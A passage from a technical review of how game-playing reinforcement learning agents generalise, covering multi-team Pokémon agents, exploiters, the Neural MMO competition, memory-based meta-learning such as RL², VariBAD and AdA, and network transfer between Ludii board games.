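This falls below one half when q is above about 0.46, so the specialist is the better choice only if nearly half of all matches are the exact one it practised.

Real tournaments fall between the two tests. A player keeps one team throughout and faces many others, so the agent's own team would be familiar but the opponent's often would not. Wei and colleagues changed the two sides separately, while Angliss and colleagues changed both together. A specialist might keep more of its advantage in a tournament than on unseen teams, because it would still have trained with its own team's moves.

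The results on the shared team also don't fit on a single scale of strength. The 1-team agent is 146 Elo points above the 4-team agent, which is 66 above the 16-team agent, which is 103 above the 64-team agent. These differences add up to 315 points, which predicts that the 1-team agent will beat the 64-team agent 86% of the time, but it won only 70%. On unseen teams, the same calculation predicts that the 64-team agent will beat the 1-team agent 70% of the time, close to the 67% it achieved. The 1-team agent's reinforcement learning consisted entirely of matches against itself with one team, which may have left it weaker against styles of play other than its own.

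All these win rates compare agents with one another, so an agent can beat the 1-team agent on unseen teams without playing those teams well. Testing the 64-team agent against a fixed opponent of known strength, such as a rule-based program, would help show whether it is competent with a new team.

Some of the unseen teams closely resembled training teams. The researchers scored the similarity of the unseen and training teams from 0 to 1, counting shared creatures and then their moves, items and other details. The average was between 0.51 and 0.56 in the five runs, and the highest score was about 0.95 in each. Separate win rates for the most and least similar teams would show how well the agents' skill carries over to less familiar teams.

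All four agents began by imitating the human battles, so even the 1-team agent had learned something about other teams. Those battles may also have included some of the 72 teams or near-copies of them. A 1-team agent without this imitation training could well do worse on unseen teams, which would make the benefit of more training teams look larger.

### Exploiters and human opponents

All four agents were easy to beat with an opponent trained for that purpose. Angliss and colleagues froze each agent and trained a new one, called an exploiter, solely to beat it. Both sides used the shared team. The exploiter's win rate reached about 100% in almost every case.

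When both sides have the same team, neither starts with an advantage, so an agent that played an equilibrium strategy would win at least half its games on average against any opponent. All four agents fell far short of this. Nearly every exploiter reached the maximum win rate, so the final win rates are of little use for comparing how serious the agents' weaknesses were.

The 1-team agent held up noticeably better when its exploiter started from random weights, but it lost that advantage when the exploiter started from the imitation network. The agent still had weaknesses, but they were probably harder to find by trial and error. The 64-team agent might do better if the test used other teams, since the shared team was only one of the 64 it had to learn.

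An agent trained to beat one opponent can be less reliable against another, even with the same heroes and map. Wei and colleagues trained agent A against the built-in program in Honor of Kings, then trained agent B against a frozen copy of A, with Diaochan on both sides. B won every test match against A. Against the built-in program, A won 91% of matches with a standard deviation of 3 points, while B won 81% with a standard deviation of 25.

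Agent A had an Elo rating of 2,372 and agent B had one of 1,186. On the usual scale, A should beat B about 99.9% of the time, but A lost every match. No single rating per agent can represent a result like this one. Elo is still reasonable for comparing overall strength, and Wei and colleagues recommend it because it takes all opponents into account.

Angliss and colleagues also had three people play five consecutive games each against their strongest agent, the 1-team agent trained by self-play after imitation. They encouraged the players to look for weaknesses and take as long as they liked over each move. The agent beat an intermediate player in all five games and an advanced player in two of five. It also won at least one of its games against Aaron Traylor, a regional champion who had competed several times at the world championships. To the researchers' knowledge, no AI had previously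 beaten a player of that level in this format.

Fifteen games are too few for a precise estimate. An agent that wins five out of five could have a true win rate as low as 48%, and one that wins two out of five could have a true rate anywhere from about 5% to 85%. The testers reported that the agent played well at first but had noticeable lapses in certain situations, and that strong players could adapt and beat it after enough games. This fits the exploiter results. Training on more teams would not obviously solve this problem, since the agent was playing the team it knew best.

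### New tasks, maps and opponents at once

In games with more than two players, tests can vary more than the lineups. *Results of the NeurIPS 2023 Neural MMO Competition on Multi-task Reinforcement Learning* (Choe, Suárez and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest with over 200 participants whose final matches changed the task, the map and the opponents together.

Neural MMO simulates 128 agents in a world with resources, monsters and a market for items. Each agent must find food and water to survive. At the start of a match, it receives a task, such as reaching a place, acquiring an item or defeating other agents.

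Every task is a short piece of code that checks whether the agent has met a condition. A language model converts this code into a list of numbers, which the policy receives as an extra input. Tasks with similar code get similar numbers, so an agent that has learned to reach level 3 in a skill has some basis for attempting level 5. The language model doesn't choose any actions. The policies are small, and the organisers' baseline had 3.9 million weights.

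Participants could train on 1,297 tasks, many of them as easy as eating and drinking. The organisers scored the agents on 63 harder tasks. The two sets overlapped by 22.3% in the types of condition they used, so most of the test involved new types. The overlap fell to 2.1% when details such as the particular item or level also had to match.

The preliminary stage of scoring used four maps, and copies of one policy controlled all 128 agents. In the final, nine policies controlled 14 agents each in a shared world, and an untrained policy controlled the remaining two. The final ran for 1,800 matches on 256 maps that the organisers had kept out of training. The table gives the share of tasks each entry completed and the number of maps it used in training.

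| Entry | Training maps | With copies of itself | Against rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takeru | 1,280 | 17.09% | 25.21% |
| Yao Feng | 1,024 | 16.56% | 24.88% |
| Saidinesh | 128 new ones per run | 10.65% | 12.56% |
| Mori | not reported | 8.84% | 10.61% |
| Jimyhzhu | 256 | 8.14% | 10.07% |
| Baseline | 128 | 5.98% | 6.39% |

With 14 agents in each of 1,800 matches, a policy made 25,200 attempts in the final. If the attempts are independent, the standard error of its score is about 0.3 points, so the 0.33-point gap between the top two entries could easily be due to chance. After further tests, the organisers declared a tie.

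The best policies scored much higher against rivals than with copies of themselves, so a policy's score can rise by half without any change in its skill. Choe and colleagues attribute the difference to the opponents, since 127 copies of a strong policy compete hard for the same resources. The maps also differed between the two stages, but the scores support their explanation. Takeru gained 8 points and the baseline only 0.4, as expected if weak policies hinder each other less.

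Both winners used many more training maps than the baseline. Takeru's team had noticed that completion rates differed greatly from map to map. It also rescaled all continuous inputs to between 0 and 1, and this revised network clearly outperformed the original under the same training conditions. The baseline ended practice matches when fewer than eight agents survived, which removed the late stages when agents could attempt difficult tasks. Takeru's team let these matches continue. It also kept a reward for producing varied events, such as buying or using items, and dropped rewards for regaining health and moving around.

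Yao Feng added memory to the network, removed useless inputs and stopped the agents from attacking neutral characters, because these fights often killed the agents. Other reward changes encouraged good health, experience, armour and gold. Takeru's team left memory out because of constraints in the evaluation set-up, although it believed memory would help. Yao Feng left out the reward for varied events because it had not proved very useful. The two entries still finished level, so neither memory nor that reward can have been essential.

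Each entry changed many things at once, so the final ranking doesn't show how much the extra maps contributed. Time often limited the participants' own tests, and luck played a part. Mori's team accidentally gave agents a small reward for dying instead of a penalty, which seemed to help. When the organisers retrained the top five entries, four kept their ranks and matched or beat their original results. The fifth, Mori's, did not quite reproduce its original result, which the organisers attributed to random variation between training runs.

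It is also unclear how much the agents used their task descriptions. Across 86 entries in the preliminary stage, the rankings by tasks completed and by survival time had a correlation of 0.91. An agent that stays alive, gathers resources and fights well will complete some tasks whatever their descriptions contain. Giving each agent the description of a different task would test this. If its completion rate barely changed, general survival skill would explain most of its score. Even the winners failed about three-quarters of the test tasks, but the published results lack scores on the training tasks and maps, so one can't calculate how much performance the agents lost on new ones.

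### Whether the training budget explains the loss

An agent trained for a fixed number of steps gets less practice with each team as the number of teams grows. Angliss and colleagues trained every method for the same number of steps. If that number also stayed the same as teams were added, and teams were drawn at random, a 64-team agent would control the shared team in one match out of 64, and both sides would have it in only one match out of 64 × 64 = 4,096. The 1-team agent plays that exact matchup every time, so it would be surprising if it did not win.

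However, the results don't closely follow the amount of practice. The 4-team agent controlled the shared team 16 times as often in practice as the 64-team agent, yet both won about 30% of their matches against the specialist. The extra practice probably helped, since the 4-team agent beat the 64-team agent two times out of three. But matches between the agents are a poor way to measure how much it helped, because giving each agent a single skill rating can't account for all their results on the shared team.

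The network may also be too small or unsuited to the problem. Angliss and colleagues suspect that predicting how battles will go for many different teams is too complex for a network that chooses moves without looking ahead, and they suggest adding search. OpenAI listed network size among the possible reasons for its slow progress with added heroes. Neither group tested its explanation.

A longer training run alone would not settle the matter, because learning can stall for other reasons. Beukman, Khetarpal and colleagues (2026) found in *Preventing Learning Stagnation in PPO by Scaling to 1 Million Parallel Environments* that some plateaus in PPO training are not caused by too little capacity or exploration. In Kinetix, a collection of varied two-dimensional physics tasks, standard set-ups stopped improving before ten billion steps. When the researchers ran over a million copies of the environment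 in parallel, performance kept improving up to a trillion steps. They kept the learning rate and batch size unchanged and made more updates from each round of experience. An agent whose results have levelled off may therefore still be able to improve with the same network.

The Neural MMO competition is further evidence that the training budget alone does not explain the results. All entries had the same limit, equivalent to eight hours on one A100 graphics processor, and the best completed almost four times as many tasks as the baseline. Part of that gap may come from extra practice, since faster hardware allowed the retrained entries 15 to 22 million steps, compared with 10 million for the original baseline. But results within that range still differed by a factor of two and a half, so network design, rewards and training conditions also mattered.

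An experiment could separate these causes by changing one part of the 64-team training at a time and measuring how much strength the agent regains on the shared team.

| Change | What a recovery would suggest |
|---|---|
| 64 times as many matches, same network | Each team had too little practice |
| Larger network, same matches | The network was too small |
| More parallel games and updates, same total matches | The learning process had stalled |
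| Same network, trained to imitate 64 specialists | The network could hold the skills, but reinforcement learning had not found them |

The last row uses the distillation step from curriculum self-play learning, where a student came close to the strength of its four teachers but had about twice as many weights as each. A fair test in Pokémon would need the student and the specialists to have networks of the same size.

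Every version would need several training runs and the same fixed set of opponents, including some that none of the agents had faced in training. The researchers would also need to test each version on unseen teams, since a change that restored the agent's strength with the shared team could weaken it with others. If training on 64 times as many matches improved results with both the shared team and unseen teams, the trade-off would mostly be a matter of how much the agent trained. If results improved with the shared team but got worse with unseen teams, the agent would be memorising its training teams.

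The full experiment would take a lot of training. If a 1-team agent trains for a day, an agent on the same hardware would need 64 days to get as much practice with each of 64 teams, and 11 years to get as much in every pairing of teams. Tencent's results suggest that agents need far less practice than that in each pairing, because much of what they learn carries over. The 4-team agent would be an easier place to start. It already lost 70% of its games to the specialist, and it would need only 4 days to get a day's practice with each team, or 16 days to get a day's practice in each pairing.

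## Learning during play through memory

Even an agent that has practised in many settings may not be able to see which rules apply in its current match. It then has to work them out as it plays and adapt through its memory, while its weights stay fixed. This section covers uncertainty about the game itself, and a later section covers how memory can also help against an unfamiliar opponent.

In the two-button game from the first section, remembering one press was enough. In longer games, finding out the rules can use up time or even a whole match, so the agent also has to learn when the information is worth it.

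### A best-of-five example

For example, an agent might play a best-of-five series under one of two equally likely rule variants. The variant stays the same throughout the series, but the agent can't see which one it is. The agent has one tactic for each variant. The right tactic wins 70% of matches and the wrong one wins 30%.

If the chance of winning each match is p, the chance of winning the series is

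p³[1 + 3(1 − p) + 6(1 − p)²],

where the terms in brackets stand for series that end after three, four and five matches. This gives 83.7% for the right tactic and 16.3% for the wrong one. An agent that sticks to one tactic has the right one half the time, so it wins 50% of series.

Suppose the agent can also scout. It wins a scouting match only 30% of the time, but it learns the variant and can play the right tactic from then on. If it wins the scouting match, it needs two of the other four, which has a probability of 0.916. If it loses, it needs three of the four, which has a probability of 0.652. Its chance of winning the series is therefore

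0.3 × 0.916 + 0.7 × 0.652 ≈ 0.73.

Even if the agent lost every scouting match, it would still win 65% of series.

The agent can also learn something from the results of ordinary matches. A win with one tactic raises the probability of the matching variant from 50% to 70%, and a loss lowers it to 30%, so the agent should switch tactics after losing the first match. Without scouting, the agent can win at most about 63% of series. In a best-of-three, it has less time to use what it learns from scouting, and it wins 62% of series with scouting, compared with 58% without.

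Scouting during a match lowers the chance of winning that match from 50% to 30%, so an agent trained to win each match separately would learn not to scout.

### Training on the whole series

To make early exploration worthwhile, researchers train the agent on series of matches and count the total return. Let n be the number of matches in a series and Rₖ(π, c) the return of policy π from match k in setting c. The objective is

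Jₙ(π) = Σ p(c) E[R₁(π, c) + R₂(π, c) + … + Rₙ(π, c)],

with the sum running over all settings. The policy chooses each action from the history h of observations, actions and rewards so far, so it computes π(a | h) instead of π(a | s). The agent keeps its memory from one match to the next and clears it when the setting changes. Ordinary reinforcement learning then adjusts the weights to increase Jₙ. Nobody has to program the agent to explore, because exploring in the first match increases the total whenever it helps enough in the later ones.

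Another way to understand this objective is as planning under a belief about the hidden setting. The belief b(c) is the probability of each setting given the history. After the agent takes action a in state s and observes reward r and next state s′, Bayes' rule updates the belief:

b′(c) ∝ b(c) P(s′, r | s, a, c).

A setting gains probability if it made the observed outcome likely. The best achievable value then depends on both the state and the belief:

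V(s, b) = maxₐ E[r + V(s′, b′)].

An action can be worthwhile because it improves the reward r, the next state s′ or the belief b′. In *VariBAD*, Zintgraf, Shiarlis and colleagues (2019) call a policy that solves this problem Bayes-optimal. They explain that such a policy explores only as far as this increases the total return in the time left. In the best-of-five, the belief is a single number and one can work out the solution by hand. For most interesting problems, the exact calculation is impossible, so a network with memory has to learn an approximation.

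*Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration* (Rentschler and Roberts, 2025) tested what an agent needs to explore without a special reward for exploring. The researchers trained a language model with 3 billion weights to estimate the value of each action in Frozen Lake, a small grid game where the player must reach a goal without falling into a hole. On their scale, an agent that acts at random scores 0 and one that always wins scores 1. The trained agent scored 0.67 when each grid stayed the same for an average of 30 episodes (attempts at the game), 0.25 when it lasted for three, and about zero when every episode had a new grid. Cutting the agent's memory to a quarter of its length reduced the score from 0.67 to 0.12.

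The agent still scored 0.41 when its training ignored the rewards of later episodes. Rentschler and Roberts suggest that its choices are almost random when its memory contains little useful information, so it explores by accident. Accidental exploration probably would not make an agent scout in the best-of-five, because scouting is clearly worth less in the current match.

### RL² and VariBAD

*RL²* (Duan, Schulman and colleagues, 2016) trained such an agent with a recurrent network, which processes one step at a time and passes a list of numbers, called the hidden state, to the next step. At each step, the network received the new observation, its last action, the resulting reward and a signal for whether the episode had ended. The name refers to two levels of reinforcement learning. A slow algorithm adjusts the weights over many settings, and the trained network then acts as a fast learning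 algorithm that stores its progress in the hidden state. Hoppmann and Scholz describe RL² as the first landmark among memory-based methods. Other forms of meta-learning, such as MAML, change the weights in each new setting, as the next section explains.

The simplest test used slot machines with unknown payout rates. With five machines and ten pulls, RL² averaged 6.7 wins, compared with 5.0 for random choices and 6.6 for the Gittins index, a near-optimal method that people designed for this problem. With 50 machines and 500 pulls, RL² averaged 438.9 wins and the Gittins index 463.7.

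Duan and colleagues then trained the same kind of network to imitate the Gittins index, and it performed as well as the index. The network could therefore represent the better strategy, but reinforcement learning had not found it.

In a harder test, the agent had to find a target in a maze from first-person images. It trained on 1,000 small mazes, with two episodes in each. In 1,000 new mazes, the average length of its successful paths fell from 52.4 steps in the first episode to 39.1 in the second, so it was using what it had seen. But it sometimes forgot where the target was and searched again. When the researchers let it continue for three more episodes, its successful paths averaged 42.6, 43.5 and 43.9 steps, slightly longer than in the second. These figures come from the best training run, and the results varied greatly between runs.

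RL² leaves it to the network to decide what to store. VariBAD trains part of the network specifically to form a belief. An encoder reads the history and produces means and standard deviations for a short list of numbers, m, which stands for the hidden setting. A decoder receives m and tries to predict the states and rewards of the whole series, including those still to come. At each step t, training increases

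E[log p(τ | m)] − KL(qₜ(m) ‖ qₜ₋₁(m)).

Here τ is the full record of states and rewards, and qₜ is the encoder's belief after t steps. The first term is high when the predictions are accurate. KL measures how much two probability distributions differ, so the second term discourages changes to the belief that don't improve the predictions. The policy receives the current state and the belief with its uncertainty, and learns through reinforcement learning. After training, the agent no longer needs the decoder.

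Zintgraf and colleagues compared ways of exploring a small grid with a hidden goal. The Bayes-optimal strategy searches the possible squares systematically, and from the second episode it does as well as an agent that knows the goal. VariBAD reached that level by the third episode. Posterior sampling, a common shortcut, needed six episodes. It guesses one possible goal based on its current belief, walks straight there, and guesses again if wrong, so it often recrosses the same squares. In larger tests with simulated robots, VariBAD also earned more reward during learning than earlier methods.

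### Learning from recorded experience

RL² and VariBAD need a simulator in which the agent can play many series. Two later methods instead train a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to predict actions in existing records.

Algorithm Distillation uses records of other agents learning. Laskin, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation*, ran an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm on thousands of separate tasks and saved everything each agent did on its way from novice to expert. They then trained one transformer to predict the next action in these histories by minimising

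L = −Σ log P(aₜ | hₜ₋₁, oₜ),

where hₜ₋₁ is the history up to the previous step and oₜ the current observation. The agents in the records keep improving, so accurate prediction requires the transformer to work out how good an agent has been so far and what a slightly better one would do next. On a new task, the transformer reads its own history and repeats this improvement with its weights fixed.

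In one task, a transformer agent had to find an invisible key and then an invisible door in a dark room. The key and door could be placed in 6,561 combinations. Fewer than 2,000 of these appeared in training, but the transformer still learned to perform nearly optimally on mostly new ones. A version trained only on expert play failed to learn in most of the tasks because its records contained no examples of an agent improving. The transformer also had to see two to four episodes at once to learn a near-optimal method.

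The transformer reached slightly lower final scores than the original algorithm but learned from less experience, partly because its training can skip episodes in the recorded history. If it sees only every tenth episode, it learns to improve more from each episode to the next.

In *Supervised Pretraining Can Learn In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Xie and colleagues (2023) trained the Decision-Pretrained Transformer on examples that consist of a state, a set of past interactions from the same task, and the best action in that state. This model does not need learning histories, but it does need a known best action for each training example, which can come from an expert agent trained on that task.

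When past interactions leave the task uncertain, the transformer learns to give each action the probability that it is the best one. In the two-button game, it would give each button 50% at first, then give the better button 100% after one press. Choosing actions with these probabilities amounts to posterior sampling. Lee and colleagues proved that the method can learn faster than the algorithms that produced its training data.

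In the best-of-five, however, posterior sampling never scouts, because scouting is not the best action in either variant once the agent knows which one applies. What each method trains on therefore affects which kinds of exploration it can learn:

| Method | What it trains on | Could it learn to scout in the best-of-five? |
|---|---|---|
| RL² | Its own series of matches | Yes, if training rewards winning the series |
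| VariBAD | Its own series, plus prediction of states and rewards | Yes, under the same condition |
| Algorithm Distillation | Records of other agents learning | Only if those agents scouted |
| Decision-Pretrained Transformer | States labelled with the best action | No, because scouting is never the labelled action |

Training on whole series does not guarantee that an agent finds the scouting strategy, as the slot-machine results show.

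### DeepMind's Adaptive Agent

The early experiments used small worlds with few kinds of hidden rules. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (Bauer, Baumli and colleagues, 2023) applied RL²'s approach on a far larger scale. Its agent, AdA, plays in XLand 2.0, a simulated 3D world with more than 10^40 possible tasks, and sees it through first-person images.

Each task has a goal and rules about what happens when objects meet. For example, bringing a yellow sphere near a black cube might replace the pair with a purple cube and a black cube. Some or all of these rules can be hidden, so AdA has to try combinations. A wrong combination can destroy an object it needs, and then it has to wait for the next attempt. Each attempt lasts 10 to 40 seconds. The world then resets, but AdA keeps its memory. In training, it had one to six attempts at each task.

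AdA's memory is a transformer that can look back over recent steps. A recurrent network of the same size without this ability hardly adapted. Longer memory and larger networks both helped, and helped more when the agent had more attempts.

Most randomly generated tasks are too easy or too hard to teach the agent anything, so Bauer and colleagues selected tasks automatically. One method compared AdA's results on a new task with those of a policy that did nothing, and accepted the task only if the difference suggested that AdA could learn from it. The other, prioritised level replay, which was used for the main agent, kept an archive of the tasks with the highest estimated regret. Regret is the gap between the best possible return and the agent's own. A new task replaced the archived task with the lowest estimate if its own estimate was higher. The estimate used only the last attempt, so it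 favoured tasks that were still difficult for AdA after it had time to adapt. Both methods did much better than random selection, and the selected tasks became more complex as AdA improved.

Large networks also needed help at the start of training. When both learned from scratch, a network with 265 million transformer weights did worse than one with 23 million. The larger network clearly outperformed the smaller one when it spent its first 4 billion steps partly imitating a trained copy of it. Tencent's Honor of Kings agent used the same distillation technique, though here a larger network learned from a single small teacher.

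The researchers tested AdA on 1,000 held-out tasks and scored it relative to a copy fine-tuned on those tasks. On over 80% of the tasks, AdA scored higher on its last attempt when it had more attempts. Its first-attempt score was no worse than that of an agent trained only on single attempts, so learning to adapt did not reduce its zero-shot performance.

AdA and human players also tried 30 new hand-designed tasks. Both improved with practice, and AdA improved at least as quickly as the human players over the first few attempts. The human players reported lag, which may have lowered their scores. They solved some tasks that AdA couldn't, such as one that required using an object as a tool to move another, which is extremely rare in XLand. AdA solved some that people couldn't, probably because those tasks demanded precise control.

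The comparison covers only the time spent on each new task. AdA had already trained for 100 billion steps, equivalent to more than a century of continuous play. The scores also count only the last attempt, so they leave out what AdA lost by exploring in earlier ones, whereas every match counts in a best-of-five. AdA played XLand's game-like tasks alone or with a partner who shared its goal, so the results don't show how it would cope with an opponent who interferes while it is still working out the rules.

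### Lux AI Season 3

In the Lux AI Season 3 competition, two programs played a best-of-five series with the same randomised map and rule parameters in every match, according to Lux AI Challenge's *Lux-Design S3*. Each program saw only part of the map. Tao, Kumar and colleagues, who organised the contest, write in *Lux AI Season 3* that they designed it so that the strongest agents might play the first match "suboptimally" to explore, then use what they learned to win the rest. That design goal does not establish that the winning programs played that way.

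The ninth-place entry in *NeurIPS 2024*, by kuto_bopro (2025), combined imitation with explicit estimates of the hidden parameters. It estimated four of them from its observations: how much nebula squares reduced vision, how much energy they drained, how fast energy sources drifted, and how much weaker an attack was away from its target. The network received a mean and a variance for each. These play the same role as VariBAD's belief, except that the programmer chose the parameters and wrote the estimation method. The program also used Bayes' rule to calculate the probability that each square would score points.

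The network learned from the games of Frog Parade, one of the top teams. It trained first on 7,935 episodes that Frog Parade won, then on 1,550 that included losses. It output probabilities for moves and attacks across the map, and a separate algorithm assigned actions to the units while discouraging them from moving to the same square.

The network's input covered only the four most recent states, so anything useful from an earlier match had to reach it through the estimates. Relying on estimates works well when the published rules list what can vary, as they did in Lux. It would miss a change that nobody had anticipated, which a learned memory might at least detect. One ninth-place entry is too little evidence to tell which approach is stronger, especially since its network copied a better team's decisions.

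### Series longer than those in training

Agents with memory can have trouble when a series of attempts lasts longer than the ones they trained on. RL²'s paths became slightly longer after the two episodes it had practised. AdA, when trained on up to six attempts, kept improving until about the thirteenth. Training on up to 24 attempts, with a memory four times as long, let it continue adapting in series that lasted over half an hour. Extending the memory without training on more attempts did not help.

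Giving a policy less history than it had in training does not necessarily make it perform worse. In simple control problems, *From Policy Evaluation to Off-Policy Control* (2026) varied how much history it gave a transformer that had trained with 20 steps. The transformer's average return was highest with five steps, at 0.519, compared with 0.488 with all 20. A developer might therefore be able to prevent a decline in performance over a long series by dropping old history, but if that includes the scouting match, the agent also loses what it learned there.

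Full-length games make this problem harder. AdA makes 7.5 decisions per second, so a 45-minute match would take about 20,000 decisions and a full best-of-five series about 100,000. Laskin and colleagues used tasks with episodes of 20 to 50 steps, so four episodes took at most 200 steps. A standard transformer compares every step with every earlier one, so a history 500 times as long requires about 250,000 times as many comparisons. Laskin and colleagues name long episodes as the main limitation of their method.

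*METTA* (Najar, Hasani and colleagues, 2026) stores one summary per episode, so the policy can look up the relevant summaries at each step instead of processing the full history. Within an episode, the agent uses a small memory network whose weights change during play, which places the method between memory and fine-tuning. The agent succeeded more than half the time on types of robot-arm task that were absent from training. In a game, the summaries would have to keep any detail that later matters, such as the one exchange that revealed a changed damage value.

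### Unseen tasks and the need for memory

In *Vintix II*, Polubarov, Lyubaykin and colleagues (2026) scaled up the Decision-Pretrained Transformer to 928 million weights and 209 training tasks. Most of these tasks are control problems, such as moving robot hands, heating buildings and driving, rather than games. They tested it on 46 held-out tasks from the same ten collections as the training tasks, using a scale on which random actions score 0% and the expert that supplied the demonstrations scores 100%.

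With 2,500 steps of demonstration in its memory, the agent scored 102% on the held-out driving tasks, and 100%, 92% and 78% on three collections that involve controlling physical systems, buildings and energy use. Without a demonstration, it did about as well in eight of the ten collections but did worse in two that involve robot manipulation. Polubarov and colleagues conclude that such agents are good at using information but still limited in exploring to find it. When a competitive game changes unexpectedly, an expert demonstration is rarely available, so the results without one are more relevant.

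The agent also has separate input and output layers for each group of tasks that share the same observations and actions, and it can't transfer to a group it has no layers for. The existing layers would still fit a game after a patch that only changes numbers, but they might not after one that adds a new kind of action.

The agent may score as well without a demonstration as with one because it could do the task from the start, rather than because it explored well. In four of the ten collections of training tasks, it came close to the expert in the first episode, which left little for its memory to contribute.

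Smirnov, Ennadir and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Dynamics Randomization Test Context Inference?*, developed a way to check whether a test requires memory. They calculate how much better one could predict the next state s′ by knowing the hidden setting c, given the current state s and action a. In information theory this is the conditional mutual information

I(c; s′ | s, a).

If it is close to zero, remembering earlier steps adds almost nothing to the prediction of the next one.

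One of their examples is a grid world where a hidden wind pushes the agent in a random direction. With every position and every wind weighted equally, knowing the wind was worth 0.871 nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). At the positions the agent actually visited, this fell to 0.620, partly because the wind can't push an agent through a wall. It fell to 0.077 once the calculation also accounted for what the agent's position reveals about the wind. An agent at the eastern wall, for example, has probably been blown east, and it can see where it is without memory. When the researchers moved the agent to a random place every two steps, the value rose to 0.723.

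In another example, actions failed with a hidden probability. Knowing that probability added only 0.062 nats of information about the outcome of a step, even with all positions weighted equally, because different failure rates change a single step's outcome very little. Randomising the rules therefore does not guarantee that an agent has to infer them. Smirnov and colleagues used two grid worlds and a simple moving point, with random actions and no trained policies. Their measure also covers only one step at a time, and a difference that is negligible in one step could still decide a long match.

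In a competitive game, a more direct check would be to compare agents with and without memory between matches, but the result depends on how the agent without memory was trained. In the best-of-five example, the scouting agent wins 70% of the matches after the first. An agent trained without such memory would not scout and would win 50%, so the real benefit of memory is 20 percentage points. Clearing the scouting agent's memory before every match would make the benefit look like 40 points, because the agent would scout each time and win only 30%.

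## Starting weights that make a related game quicker to learn

Fine-tuning can change an agent's behaviour in ways that memory alone cannot, but how long it takes depends on the starting weights. Hoppmann and Scholz explain that training can progress quickly when it begins near a good solution, whereas training from random weights often takes many more steps or ends at a poor solution. A network that already plays a related game may provide good starting weights.

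### Moving a network between board games

In *Transfer of Fully Convolutional Policy-Value Networks Between Games and Game Variants*, Soemers, Mella and colleagues (2021) tested this idea on games from Ludii, a program that describes over 500 board games in a common language. Their agents trained like AlphaZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaGo. A network outputs a value estimate for each position and a probability for each move, and a tree search uses both to choose moves. The network learns from self-play to predict the search's choices and the result of the game.

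Such a network can be reused in another game only if its inputs fit that game. Ludii represents a position as a stack of grids called channels. One channel marks the squares with player 1's pieces, for example, and another marks where the last move ended. Soemers and colleagues paired channels that hold the same kind of data in both games. When a game had several types of piece, they paired types with the same name or, if no name matched, the types with the most similar written rules. They then copied the first-layer weights for every paired channel into the new network. Channels without a partner got random weights, or zeros if the agent would play without further training.

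The outputs are also grids. In games where players only place pieces, such as Hex and Go, one channel covers all ordinary moves. Games where pieces move have 49 channels, one for each combination of seven ranges of horizontal distance and seven of vertical distance. When a network is transferred from a placement game to a movement game, all 49 channels receive copies of the same weights, so at first the agent gives the same score to moves that differ only in distance and direction. When a network is transferred from a movement game to a placement game, almost nothing useful carries over to the move outputs.

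Finally, the boards may differ in size. A convolution applies the same small filter, here 3 × 3 squares, at every position on the board, so a filter that detects a local pattern on a small board also works on a large one. Many AlphaZero-style networks end with layers that have separate weights for each square, which ties them to one board size. Soemers and colleagues instead used convolutions all the way to the move probabilities, and pooled over the whole board to get the value. Their Hex network had 222,464 weights on every board from 7 × 7 to 19 × 19. Without any transfer, this design was also among the strongest in most games.

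The pairing ignores most of the rules. It treats the channels for the players' stones in Hex and Gomoku as equivalent, even though a Hex player tries to connect two sides of the board and a Gomoku player tries to get five in a row. If two games were the same game encoded in two ways, the transferred network would play both identically. When the games differ, only an experiment can show whether skill from the first helps in the second.

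### Results with and without further training

Each network trained on one game for 20 hours, using 8 GPUs and 80 CPU cores. It then played 300 matches of the target game against a network that had trained on that game for 20 hours. In a second test, the researchers fine-tuned the transferred network on the target game for another 20 hours before the matches. The table gives some of the transferred networks' win rates.

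| First game | Target game | Zero-shot | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Variants of one game* | | | |
| Hex, 9 × 9 | Hex, 19 × 19 | 100% | 100% |
| Hex, 19 × 19 | Hex, 9 × 9 | 0% | 48% |
| Gomoku, 9 × 9 | Gomoku, 19 × 19 | 19% | 78% |
| Breakthrough, small hexagonal board | Breakthrough, 8 × 8 square board | 0% | 95% |
| Hex, 11 × 11 | Misère Hex, 11 × 11 (connecting loses) | 0% | 98% |
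| *Different games* | | | |
| Minishogi | Shogi | 97% | 87% |
| Gomoku, 9 × 9 | Connect6 | 37% | 95% |
| Diagonal Hex, 13 × 13 | Hex, 13 × 13 | 0% | 0% |

Without fine-tuning, networks transferred to a larger board of the same game often did well, while those transferred to a smaller board usually lost most matches. Part of the reason is that a network gets less training in 20 hours on a large board, because each position takes longer to process and matches tend to last longer. The 9 × 9 Hex network may have beaten the 19 × 19 network so easily because the 19 × 19 network had barely learned the game. Win rates without fine-tuning mostly fell to nearly zero when the board's shape or the winning condition changed, and in most transfers between different games.

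The Shogi network probably played badly after its 20 hours of training, so beating it required little knowledge of Shogi. Even a network trained on Hasami Shogi, which has a single type of piece per player, won 53% of its Shogi matches. The Minishogi network's 97% win rate against the Shogi network is therefore weak evidence that training transfers well to a game with a bigger board and more types of piece.

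Fine-tuning brought most win rates to 50% or above. Across 30 pairs of different games about completing a line of pieces, win rates ranged from 43% to 95%. By then, however, the transferred networks had trained for 40 hours in total and their opponents for 20. This is weak transfer, as the curriculum survey from the first section defines it. It shows that an old network is worth reusing if one already has it. Testing whether it is worth training on a small board first would require a comparison with a network trained for 40 hours on the target game.

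Individual results also seem to depend heavily on luck in training. A network's hidden layers kept their size when it moved to a new game, so some transferred networks were larger than their opponents. When the researchers repeated the fine-tuning with equal sizes, the win rate for Squava to Connect6 fell from 94% to 41%, but the rate for the Yavalath network, which was exactly as large as Squava's, rose from 43% to 70%. Losing a size advantage therefore probably doesn't explain the drop. The standard error from 300 matches is at most 3 points, so these changes are also too large to come from the limited number of matches.

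### When the old game gets in the way

Negative transfer means an agent ends up worse than if it had started from scratch. The clearest cases in Ludii involve Diagonal Hex, where only diagonally connected pieces count towards a winning chain. In 11 of 30 transfers from Diagonal Hex to a version of Hex, the fine-tuned network won less than a quarter of its matches. The 13 × 13 network lost every match, despite training twice as long as its opponent.

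Soemers and colleagues suggest two causes. The rules for connecting pieces may differ so much that the old patterns lead the agent to play badly. The old value estimates may also be wrong for the new game, because some versions of Diagonal Hex often end in ties, whereas Hex never does. Self-play could make either problem last, because the network learns from its own games, which its mistakes affect.

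The researchers tried to remove such habits by resetting the last layers before fine-tuning. In tests on variants of the same game, this made little difference overall. For example, a Diagonal Hex network transferred from a 13 × 13 to an 11 × 11 board won 13% of its matches without the reset and 15% with it.

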